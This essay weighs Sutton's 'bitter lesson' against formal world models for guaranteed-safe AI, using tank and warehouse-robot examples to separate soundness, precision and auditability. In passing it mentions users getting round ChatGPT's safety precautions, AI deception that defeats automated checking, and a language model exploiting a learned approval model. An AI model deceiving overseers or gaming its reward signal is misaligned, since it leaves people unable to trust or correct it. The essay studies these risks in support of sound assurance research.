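# Does the Bitter Lesson Apply to Models Built for Safety Assurance?

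## The bitter lesson and the case for formal world models

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research that general methods which exploit growing computing power end up far ahead of methods that rely on what people already know about a problem. Critics have since used this thesis against an approach to AI safety in which people write an explicit mathematical description of the world where an AI system will act, then demand a proof, relative to that description, that the system will do no serious harm. To the critics, such a description looks like the sort of human knowledge that general methods repeatedly outperformed in Sutton's history. Defenders answer that the description has to give people good reason to trust a system, and that a contest of playing strength, as in chess, may be a poor guide to how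 well it does that.

### Sutton's history

Sutton draws his examples from four fields. In computer chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed in 1997 when the program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of possible continuations. They protested that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play that way. The same thing happened in the board game Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and all of that effort proved irrelevant once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.

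Speech recognition had followed the same pattern earlier. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from a noisy signal. The statistical entrants won, and over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate work on language. Deep learning then used even more computation and even less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks perform much better without these, using only a few structural assumptions, such as that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the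 picture.

Sutton summarizes the four cases in four observations that describe a cycle. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps at first, and they find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders progress. The breakthrough then comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Over a typical research project, the available computation looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems to be one of the only ways to improve performance. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, which favours methods that can use it. Sutton concedes that using human knowledge need not conflict with using more computation. In practice, though, time spent on one is not available for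 the other, and hand-coded knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

Deep Blue relied more on human chess knowledge than Sutton's essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, in notes he wrote as an outsider to the field, points out that it examined roughly 200 million positions a second on custom chips but evaluated them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One feature, which was critical in the second game against Kasparov, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own side's pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. It took two more decades for DeepMind's AlphaZero to reach superhuman play from the rules and self-play alone, and Nielsen guesses that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. This doesn't refute Sutton, who says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. But he doesn't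 specify how long the "long run" is, which matters to anyone choosing a method for the next five or ten years.

Sutton concludes that researchers should prefer search and learning, the two techniques that seem to keep improving however much computation they receive. He also argues that the world's contents are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about them and build in only the "meta-methods" that let a system discover this complexity for itself.

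All four contests were scored. Deep Blue won a match, the speech systems recognised more words correctly, and Sutton describes the winners as "vastly more effective" or "dramatically better". His evidence is about task performance, meaning how well a system does on average at a measured task. Nobody had to establish in advance what the winning programs would never do, and a chess program could make an inexplicable blunder now and then and still win the match.

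### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the approach now in dispute. Their position paper, which has seventeen authors including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, starts from the standards that societies already impose on aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. They argue that anyone who develops a comparably dangerous AI system should have to supply positive, quantitative evidence that it is safe. They think testing alone cannot supply this evidence because testers can miss things. For example, OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

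The proposal has three components. The first is a world model, a description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Ideally this model is formal, meaning that it is written in a language with exact rules, so anyone can work out its consequences by logic or calculation. The second is a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which establishes that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The verifier may do so with a proof, a chain of steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. It then supplies a certificate, evidence that other people can check without trusting whoever or whatever found the proof.

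As a toy example of how the pieces combine, suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that becomes dangerous above 50°C. Once a minute, the system reads a thermometer and decides whether to run the heater for the next minute.

- The world model consists of three statements. The thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 degree. A minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees. Without heating, the temperature does not rise.
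- The specification is that the temperature never exceeds 50°C.
- The verifier examines the controller and establishes that it never runs the heater after a reading of 47 or more.

The proof has two cases. If the heater runs, the reading was below 47, so the true temperature was below 48, and a minute later it is still below 50. If the heater is off, the temperature does not rise. A tank that starts at or below 50°C therefore never exceeds 50°C under any sequence of readings, including those no one has tested. The proof does not require predicting the temperature at any particular moment. But the guarantee depends on the three statements about the tank, so if a technician fits a stronger heater, the tank may overheat even though the proof is still valid.

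Without a world model, a verifier could confirm only that the controller leaves the heater off at 47 or more, which is a claim about the controller's inputs and outputs. Harm happens in the tank, and no one can prove anything about the tank without first describing it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every effect of the AI system that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can.

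They also give a simple way to account for doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand per minute for the tank, the formula gives a lower bound of about 87 per cent over a day of 1,440 minutes, so even slight doubt about a model can greatly weaken the guarantee.

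The framework allows developers to build the AI system by any method. The system can be a vast neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can establish that the network, or each output it proposes, satisfies the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy standard for checking any kind of AI, not a return to hand-coded AI.

### Six levels of world model

"World model" can mean very different things. Dalrymple and colleagues sort the possibilities into six levels, ranked by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The tank example can illustrate all six.

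- **Level 0.** There is no world model. Whatever the developers assume about the tank lies buried in the training data and in the controller's design.
- **Level 1.** The model is a trained black box. A neural network fitted to old temperature logs predicts the next reading, and nobody can tell how it arrives at the prediction.
- **Level 2.** A machine-learned system generates causal models, which state what brings about what and with what probability. People test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have written, such as the textbook equations of heat flow.
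- **Level 3.** The developers use one or more causal models, possibly drafted with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- **Level 4.** Someone has formally verified the model against the laws of physics. The limit of 2 degrees a minute would then follow, by proof, from such things as the heater's power and the heat capacity of the tank's contents.
- **Level 5.** There is again no world model, this time because the specification has to hold in every possible world. "The controller never runs the heater after a reading of 47 or more" is a claim of this sort. It is true of the controller whatever the tank does, and for the same reason it settles nothing about the temperature.

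A Level 1 network with enough data might forecast the next minute's temperature far better than the crude statement "at most 2 degrees more", but it would still rank near the bottom because the levels are not ranked by predictive accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people may sometimes have to trade interpretability against accuracy, especially when the model has to cover human behaviour. They allow one system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its machinery and weaker ones of its social surroundings.

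The authors also don't insist that people write every model by hand. Engineers have done so for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and the authors think manual work gives the best grasp of a model's assumptions. But they doubt that people could write an accurate enough model unaided for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem. A language model might instead write the world model as a readable program, which could reach Level 2, Level 3 or possibly Level 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The authors expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties with this approach, and Sutton's argument would lead a reader to expect the same.

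Models on this scale are still a plan. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, until recently directed a £59 million programme on the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that the programme's world-modelling work had so far produced mostly theory and nothing an outsider could try, and that he expected useful tools at the end of 2027.

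### The objection and the replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal from within the group that wrote it, says people often take the bitter lesson to imply that symbolic approaches in general are doomed. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the claim that chess was the easy case for human knowledge. The rules were fixed and known, the board had 64 squares, and experts had centuries of theory to draw on, yet hand-coded knowledge still lost. A world model for an AI system that designs drugs or runs a supply chain has no complete set of rules to start from. Sutton's second conclusion also applies directly to such a model, because the things he tells researchers to stop building in include simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which are much of what a hand-written world model would contain.

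Verified flight controllers are weak evidence that formal world models escape the bitter lesson, because Sutton's argument predicts early success. On his view, built-in knowledge always helps at first. The trouble should come later, as AI systems improve with every increase in computation while the world models used to evaluate them improve only as fast as experts can write them. Eventually a system will propose something that its world model cannot assess, such as software that may contain a hidden security hole. A model too crude to distinguish the secure version from the flawed one must either approve both or block both, and a model that can distinguish them needs much of the capability of the system it evaluates. Limiting the model to facts that matter for safety may help less than hoped, because almost anything in an open environment can influence those facts.

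A safeguard that blocks most useful work will also fail in the market. Dalrymple (2024) acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of the ARIA programme, that a system's safety does not matter unless people will accept the system as a substitute for less safe alternatives.

One reply disputes the relevance of Sutton's history without contesting the history itself. Sutton compared methods by task performance, whereas a formal world model is made to justify confidence in a claim about a system and is judged by whether that confidence is justified. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that such a model must above all be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true, and that it can be sound without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50" can support a guarantee even though it leaves the actual temperature open. Dalrymple made a related point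 to The Cognitive Revolution, saying that a world model in his sense is a basis for answering questions, not a simulator. One such question is whether one can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. A black box might forecast hurricanes better and still give a regulator no grounds for accepting that bound. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the world models, which are to serve as the root of trust for everything certified using them.

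The bitter lesson can even sound like a reason to worry about assurance. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* uses it to forecast that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably keep revealing little about how they work. If that is right, justified trust in those systems will be scarce, but it does not follow that people can manage without that trust.

Another reply is that Sutton's view supports formal world models. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that he opposed hard-coded heuristics and favoured search and learning, the techniques behind AI assistants that draft models and look for proofs. Dalrymple quotes Sutton's essay with approval and concludes that people cannot hard-code the language for writing the world models. His programme instead looks for a "meta-ontology", a general framework that can host many modelling languages.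 Nora Ammann keeps this aim in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 second version of the programme's thesis. In her plan, AI agents produce the proofs while people concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

ARIA also abandoned a planned effort to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, because Dalrymple had come to expect that general-purpose frontier models would soon supply many of the same abilities by default (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann says the decision moved £18 million to other work.

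These two replies are in some tension. The more of the modelling that machines do, the less the proposal resembles hand-coded chess knowledge, but somebody still has to vouch for what the machines write. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rejects full automation because it would leave people exposed to the machines' mistakes or deliberate deception, and asks that the models ideally stay fully open to human audit. In the proponents' view, then, trust has to come from human understanding, which is also where a follower of Sutton would expect the bottleneck. Does the record of chess, Go, speech and vision still give people a reason to bet against models that humans can write and read when they need a justified claim about what a system will never do, rather than a high score?

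## What makes a model fit to support a guarantee

ISO's vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The confidence has to be justified, so a guess provides no assurance even if it turns out to be right. Assurance also always concerns a particular claim about a robot, not the robot in general.

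The standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property and on the uncertainty about that property, for a certain period and under stated conditions. For example, a claim about a warehouse robot might be that over the next year, on floors whose friction lies within a stated range, the robot will stop within half a metre of braking in at least 999,999 cases out of a million. ISO adds that it can be worth paying to reduce the uncertainty about a value even if the best estimate of that value stays the same. Such work would not have improved a system's score in the contests that Sutton describes.

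Engineers set out their grounds for a guarantee in an assurance case, which links claims to evidence through an explicit argument. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), engineers working on systems such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems need an almost complete understanding of how the system works, what hazards it poses, how the design removes or reduces them, and how anyone can be sure of all this.

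Confidence in this sense is separate from how well the system performs. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask for an assurance case to establish both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. A robot may be perfectly safe even though nobody has good grounds for saying so, and engineers can have excellent grounds for claiming that a robot fails once in every thousand stops.

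### A robot that has to stop

Suppose a robot is crossing a level floor at 2 metres per second when it brakes and its wheels lock. The coefficient of friction, μ, is high for floors with good grip and low for slippery ones. As the robot slides, friction removes μmg joules of energy per metre, where m is the robot's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A robot moving at speed v has ½mv² joules of kinetic energy, so it stops after v²/(2μg) metres. The mass cancels out, so at a given speed the stopping distance depends only on the floor.

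The engineers might train a model on records from dry floors, where μ is close to 0.7. The model predicts a stopping distance of about 0.29 m, and its average error on dry floors is tiny. Or they might assume only that μ is between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a range of 0.25 to 1.02 m. The most cautious option would be a model that allows any stopping distance.

If there is a wall half a metre ahead, a planner that relies on the learned model will approve the stop, because the model predicts that the robot will stop 21 cm short of the wall. But if someone has just mopped the floor and μ is 0.2, the robot needs 1.02 m to stop, and it hits the wall at more than two-thirds of its original speed. A planner that relies on the interval model will refuse the stop, because stopping in half a metre from this speed takes a μ of at least 0.41, and the model's interval includes lower values.

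The interval model can fail too. On a patch of oil with a μ of 0.1, the robot slides 2.04 m, twice the model's upper limit, so it would crash even with 1.5 m of clearance. In ISO's terms, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound only if its premises are also true. The argument from the friction range to the stopping distance is still valid on oil, but it is no longer sound because the premise that μ lies within that range is false.

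The engineers could widen the range to include oil. To see how this affects the forecasts, suppose 19 in 20 stops happen on a dry floor (μ = 0.7) and the rest on a wet floor (μ = 0.2). The table gives each model's average error in that warehouse, using the midpoint of a range as the forecast.

| Model | Stopping distance from 2 m/s | Average error | True on the wet floor? | True on oil? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
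| Learned on dry floors | 0.29 m | 0.04 m | No | No |
| μ from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 1.02 m | 0.35 m | Yes | No |
| μ from 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 2.04 m | 0.82 m | Yes | Yes |
| Any distance | No limit | No forecast | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy, in the usual machine-learning sense of how close predictions come to the truth on average, ranks these models from top to bottom. Soundness ranks them from bottom to top. (The word "accuracy" causes some confusion in this debate, because *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses it for something close to soundness and calls the narrowness of a claim "exactness".)

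For many purposes the learned model is the right choice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The developers found the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat hardest to model, and settled on an approximation with three extra springs. Nobody had certified a limit on the approximation's error, but a bad prediction would only lose the robot a point, and the approximation was good enough for it to beat most human players.

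### Soundness and over-approximation

In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues trace the word "soundness" to mathematical logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. For bug-finding tools, it came to mean the ability to detect every possible error of a certain class. Everything in a sound world model is true, so nobody who reasons correctly from it will call an unsafe case safe.

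A claim can be sound even when the outcome is uncertain. If the engineers claim that the robot has at most a 1 per cent chance of overshooting, and the true chance is 0.2 per cent, their claim is sound.

The usual way to make a model sound is over-approximation, which means allowing every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* explains that an analysis can stay sound when the program's model is simplified, as long as the simplification removes no behaviours. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact breaks this rule, because a short program can be correct for exact numbers and still fail, even fatally, due to rounding. The learned stopping model has the same kind of fault, since it leaves out what happens on wet floors.

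The safe direction for a model's errors depends on the claim it supports. *Heap Abstractions for Static Analysis* (2014), a survey of ways to analyse how programs use memory, distinguishes information about what may happen from what must happen. A list of things that may happen can safely include too much, while a list of things that must happen can safely leave some out. The robot's engineers need both lists. By overestimating how far the robot may slide, they underestimate the range of clearances in which it is certain to stop, and an error in that direction cannot cause a crash.

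Dalrymple and colleagues give an exact condition for soundness in models that describe change over time. Let X be the set of real states of the world, and let f be the real dynamics, which assign to each state a probability distribution over the states that may follow. Let A be the set of states in the model, and g the model's dynamics. A relation, a, links each real state to the model states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction of the world if

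f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Each side reads from left to right, and ⪯ means roughly "stays within". On the left, the world changes and we then describe the result in the model's terms. On the right, we describe the starting state in the model's terms and then apply the model's dynamics. The condition requires that the world's next state, described in the model's terms, is always among the outcomes the model allows.

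Leaving probabilities aside, one can check this for a single tenth of a second of braking, during which friction reduces the robot's speed by 0.981 × μ metres per second. Starting from 2 m/s, the interval model allows any speed from 1.22 to 1.80 m/s. A real robot slows to 1.31 m/s on the dry floor and 1.80 m/s on the wet floor, so both satisfy the condition. On oil it slows only to 1.90 m/s, which the model excludes, so the condition fails. If the condition holds for every state, a verifier can apply it to each following tenth of a second until the robot has stopped, and so use a statement about single steps to support a claim that the robot never hits the wall.

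A model can also leave a probability unspecified. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model answers each query with a set of one or more probability distributions. If engineers know only that between 1 and 10 per cent of the floor is wet, the set contains a distribution for every figure in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model lists what a warehouse worker might do without assigning probabilities to the actions, and the verifier has to show that the robot is safe whichever action the worker takes. The model can then stay readable, because nobody has to simulate a human being accurately.

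### Precision

The model that allows any stopping distance would satisfy an engineer who wanted only soundness, because it is true on every floor. But it lacks precision, which is how narrowly a model confines what can happen. It therefore gives a planner no grounds for approving any stop, so the robot would have to stay where it is.

Researchers in program analysis call this extreme "top", the result that rules nothing out. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) describes warnings that developers added to Mopsa, a tool that examines programs without running them. One warning appears when the analysis of an expression yields top. Another appears when an assignment that the program can reach yields "bottom", the result that rules everything out. That result must be false, so it reveals a bug that makes the analyser unsound. The developers fix soundness bugs as soon as possible,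 but they regard imprecision as less critical because it usually results from making the analysis faster.

A vague model can still be unsound. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) notes that imprecise program analyses may raise false alarms and still miss real errors. For the robot, a range of 0 to 0.9 m is wider than the interval model's 0.25 to 1.02 m, yet it is false on the wet floor.

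The less precise the model, the slower the robot has to go. With half a metre of clearance, a robot on the dry floor could stop safely from 2.6 m/s, but the interval model supports a limit of only 1.4 m/s because the floor might be wet. If the engineers extend the range to cover oil, the limit falls to 1.0 m/s. They could extend it again to cover ice, but at some point they have to decide which conditions the robot must handle. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, nuclear engineers make the same decision by defining worst-case events that a plant has to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.

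The engineers can recover the lost speed by finding out more about the floor. Suppose they fit a moisture sensor that never reads "dry" unless μ is at least 0.5. After a dry reading, the possible stopping distances from 2 m/s shrink to between 0.25 and 0.41 m, and the planner can approve the stop in front of the wall. After a wet reading, it uses the original range. If the sensor reads "dry" on every dry floor, the average error in the warehouse drops from 35 cm to about 6 cm, close to the learned model's 4 cm. The new model is as sound as the old one, provided the sensor really never reads "dry" when μ is below 0.5. The more accurate of two models is therefore not always the less sound one.

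*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is right that a guarantee needs true claims before it needs exact ones. But making a sound model more precise means ruling out things that don't happen, and that takes knowledge of the world, so defenders of formal world models can separate assurance from prediction only so far. The same problem arises with the proposal to list a worker's possible actions without probabilities. If the model allows the worker to run at any speed, no robot that moves can be provably safe around people, so the engineers have to set a maximum speed that people don't in fact exceed. Sutton's argument that learning extracts more from data than people can write down is relevant wherever a model needs this kind of knowledge.

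Even careful models can be imprecise. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* cites a theorem that no method for verifying programs with unlimited memory can be sound, fully automatic, certain to finish, and able to prove every true result. A method with the first three properties will therefore sometimes fail to approve a correct program. In practice, most tools that analyse whole programs give up some soundness instead. Their developers could handle the awkward features of a programming language soundly by assuming that such a feature might do anything, but the analysis would be too slow or too vague to use. People who build formal world models will face similar pressure, and their models cover much more than a program.

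The precision a model needs depends on the claim it supports. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The core does not contain enough fissile material for that, so engineers can rule it out without a detailed model of the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this argument to one in which the core does contain enough material and engineers calculate that an explosion is very unlikely. They also note that operators can keep a reactor within safe limits by monitoring a few quantities, such as flow, temperature and pressure, without a detailed model of what happens inside the core.

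### Verifiability, auditability and similar properties

Even a sound and precise model can't support a guarantee unless it is verifiable, meaning that a person or a program can establish, by proof or calculation, whether a system meets its specification according to the model. The interval model makes this easy because stopping distance always falls as friction rises, so the verifier can cover every floor in the range by calculating only the distance for a μ of 0.2. If the engineers instead used a neural network that estimates friction from camera images, the verifier would have to account for every image the camera could produce. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a more abstract model can make verification easier but predictions less accurate.

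A model is auditable if qualified people can inspect it and find its errors. Auditability differs from interpretability, which means that people can understand how a model arrives at its output. Suppose the learned model computes d = 0.073v². This formula is easy to understand, and it gives 0.29 m at 2 m/s. But it contains nothing about floors, so a reader has no reason to ask about them. By contrast, a warehouse manager who knows that a forklift leaks onto the floor can dispute the statement "μ lies between 0.2 and 0.8". An engineer might also notice that v²/(2μg) leaves out the brakes' response time. At 2 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 0.2 m, which raises the worst case from 1.02 to 1.22 m. Auditability makes it possible to find such errors but does not ensure that people will.

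Reliability and robustness describe how a system behaves, whether or not anyone has grounds to expect it. A reliable system consistently performs as required over time. A robot that depends on the learned model may go for months without a crash if walls are seldom so close when the floor is wet. A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change. A guarantee can be less robust than the machine it covers. Once μ drops below 0.2, the interval model supports no conclusion about the robot, whereas a learned controller that eases off whenever its wheels slip might cope well with oil. Even if it would, the robot has no assurance without evidence that the controller will cope.

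No property of the model guarantees that anyone will think of oil. Engineers have a separate procedure, called hazard analysis, for finding circumstances that could lead to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the assurance of critical systems into eight steps and find only three of them in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues: describing the environment, writing the safety specification, and verifying the system against it. They accept that the other steps may be implicit, but they want explicit attention to hazard analysis, the validation of the safety requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the process. On this view, even an excellent world model provides only part of the support for a guarantee.

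The learned model and the interval model can also be used together. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs in which a simpler component, called a guard, checks what an AI system proposes to do. The warehouse robot could plan its routes with the learned model while a guard uses the interval model to veto any speed at which the worst-case stopping distance exceeds the clearance. The robot would move somewhat more slowly, but nobody would have to trust the learned model to keep it from hitting the wall.

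The guard needs the clearance as an input. A rangefinder can measure the distance to a wall, but a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it is difficult to build guards for such systems without using machine learning for perception. If a guard uses machine learning, the guarantee depends on a learned component, and someone has to find grounds for trusting the component to detect obstacles.

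## The lesson's premises, tested against assurance

Sutton's 2019 essay never discusses safety proofs. To get from it to the conclusion that people should stop building formal world models by hand, a critic needs four premises, each with some basis in the text:

1. Rival methods compete on one measured criterion.
2. Researchers can turn extra computation into gains on that criterion.
3. Human knowledge is only a means to those gains, and building it in eventually holds progress back.
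4. Good approximations are enough.

If all four premises are true of formal world models, a model written by experts is a stopgap, and the effort of writing it will look wasted once learned models catch up. Defenders of expert-written models need to refute only one premise. But critics can often replace a refuted premise with a weaker version, and some of these weaker versions still challenge the defenders' position.

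### One measured criterion

The first premise rests on Sutton's claim that general methods are "the most effective", which he supports with contests that all had a score.

Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, observes that an operator who lets a predictive model control a power grid or a chemical process is accepting its worst case, not its average, and so wants "a certificate rather than a scoreboard". For every action, Ghosh would require the model either to predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or to report that it cannot. A mediocre model that reliably identifies when it cannot do so would meet this requirement, even though a more accurate model that fails without warning would not.

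Ghosh's main example is a model that engineers used in the early 2010s to control the cooling of a data centre. It condensed about a hundred temperature readings into ten or fewer numbers and predicted how the temperatures would respond to a change in the air conditioning. Before each prediction, it calculated a bound on its own error. The certified uncertainty was a few per cent in conditions like those in its data and roughly 10 per cent outside them, and the engineers judged forecasts more than some tens of seconds ahead to be untrustworthy. Even so, the model cut the energy used for cooling by tens of per cent compared with the cautious settings it replaced. The engineers had fitted it to measurements, so a demand for certificates does not necessarily favour hand-written models.

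In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) adds that errors in what a system observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions, no matter how well its model predicts.

A critic can accept the new criterion and still ask which methods meet it best. Once people agree on what a certificate must establish, they can compare methods by how narrow their bounds are, how many useful actions they approve and how much expert time they take. Ghosh proposes a benchmark that would score a model's refusals alongside its accuracy. General methods might come out ahead in such comparisons too, so it isn't enough for defenders to say that assurance is not a competition.

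But the new contest would be harder to judge than chess. Methods would have to be sound to enter, because a method that approves 5 per cent more actions is no better if it does so by occasionally approving a fatal one. The judges would also need to identify false certificates, which is harder than seeing who won a chess game because a false certificate about a rare event may go unnoticed for years.

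### Turning computation into gains

The falling cost of computation matters to Sutton because search and learning seem to keep improving however much computation they receive. In assurance, the benefit depends on what the computation is used for. A verifier with a million times more computing power could handle a much more complicated tank controller, but it could not detect that a technician had fitted a stronger heater unless a person or sensor observed the change.

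Learning faces a similar limit. Ghosh points out that the most informative conditions, such as faults and temperatures beyond the safe range, are the ones a prudent operator refuses to create. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because its programmers had supplied an exact world model, the rules of the game. As Nielsen notes, starting from those rules let it play as many games against itself as its computers allowed, and losing did no damage.

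*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) builds on this advantage. Its world models are programs with verified behaviour, and running them produces any number of correctly labelled examples for training a language model. The method solved a small planning puzzle, in which an agent must get through a locked door, without any practice, whereas DreamerV3, which learns its world model from experience, needs 10,000 to 100,000 interactions. The paper leaves tasks that involve long sequences of actions or a lot of perception to learned models. Within the method's range, the explicit model makes the extra computation useful. If the model were incorrect, the same process would produce any number of wrong examples.

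In *The Sweet Lesson*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) instead concludes from Sutton's thesis that solutions to AI safety should themselves scale with computation. One of his examples is debate, in which a longer argument between AI assistants should give people more confidence that the assistants are being honest. Another is Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", a proposed safeguard that estimates the probability of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues expect its estimates to converge on the correct prediction with more computation.

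Hoogland adds the condition that the result such a procedure approaches, given unlimited resources, must be safe. A procedure can improve steadily by its own measure and still go wrong. A comment under the essay gives the example of training a language model against a second model that imitates human approval. The score from the second model keeps rising, but true quality eventually falls as the language model learns to exploit the second model's errors. Making the second model larger narrows the gap between score and quality.

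Formal guarantees can scale in Hoogland's sense too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's 2025 defence of the proposal, distinguishes a proof that a bound holds now from a proof that an estimate would become correct with enough computation. The first might establish that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C. With the second, the current figure can't be fully trusted, because the calculation may have missed some possibilities, but it becomes more trustworthy the longer the computer runs. Both guarantees are relative to a world model, and running the calculation for longer does not correct that model.

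Whether a given safety property improves with scale is partly an empirical question. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* reports that across dozens of open language models, scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Scores on others had little connection with it, and more capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy and dangerous weapons knowledge. The paper also reports that theoretical arguments predicted these patterns poorly, so general claims that computation will or won't deliver safety call for caution.

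### Human knowledge as a means

According to Sutton, AI systems need good approximations to a complex world, but the search for them should be "by our methods, not by us". In chess, leaving the search to the methods lost nothing that mattered to the result, because expert knowledge was there to win games and AlphaZero could win without it.

Part of the purpose of assurance is for people to know why a system is safe. If nobody knows why a plant is safe, its regulator is no better able to judge its safety. A safety specification also records a decision, such as how much risk a town has agreed to accept. Computation can show the town what different levels of risk would involve, but it cannot discover which level the town has agreed to.

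Built-in knowledge has also kept its value in some fields. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable when researchers build in symmetries, which are on Sutton's list of things to leave out. In the same exchange, Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. By that standard, it applies more to the behaviour of a tank's operators than to the heating of the tank.

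The critic's best reply is that human understanding doesn't grow with computing power, so it limits how much of the world an assurance model can cover. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) offers a way around this limit. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long and beyond most people, but the theorem's statement is short. If someone writes both in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a small program called a proof checker can check that every step of the proof follows fixed rules. People then have to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions.

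For Fermat's theorem, that saves a lot of work. For a safety proof, the amount saved depends on the length of the world model, because the model is among the assumptions. The tank's model is three sentences long, but a model of a national supply chain might run to thousands of pages, and a proof checker would not shorten it.

### Sutton's verification principle

*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001), written long before *The Bitter Lesson*, makes a criticism that applies to formal world models more directly than anything in the later essay. Its "verification principle" is that an AI system can build up knowledge, and keep it correct, only as far as the system itself can check it. Sutton condenses this into the slogan "Never program anything bigger than your head". If the system cannot check its own knowledge, people have to find the errors and unexpected interactions, so the system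 stays brittle and cannot outgrow what they can monitor.

Sutton applies the principle to one level of a system at a time. Deep Blue could verify that a move was good, because its search showed what the move led to. But it could not verify the scoring function it used to judge the resulting positions, because people had tuned it. The backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function. Sutton says planning systems almost never checked their information about what each action does. Programmers can enter this accurately for chess, where the rules settle the outcome of every move, but not for everyday actions, such as taking a bagel to a colleague who may or may not be in her office. Yet AI researchers assumed that people would enter all these models correctly by hand, even though the models might make up most of a system's knowledge.

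A collection of action models is a world model as Dalrymple and colleagues use the term, so Sutton's complaint is about the component that people would write by hand. The complaint doesn't depend on how well the system performs. In a note dated three days earlier, Sutton (2001) wrote that a better system is not enough for AI, because "it matters how the system was made". He wanted people to give an AI system as much responsibility as possible for the correctness of its own knowledge.

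A proof checker answers only part of this criticism. It verifies that a conclusion follows from the world model, much as Deep Blue's search verified a move, and it needs no human help however long the proof is. But it takes the world model as given. If the model includes the statement that a minute of heating adds at most 2 degrees, the checker cannot confirm it, just as a database of common-sense facts cannot find out whether birds have wings.

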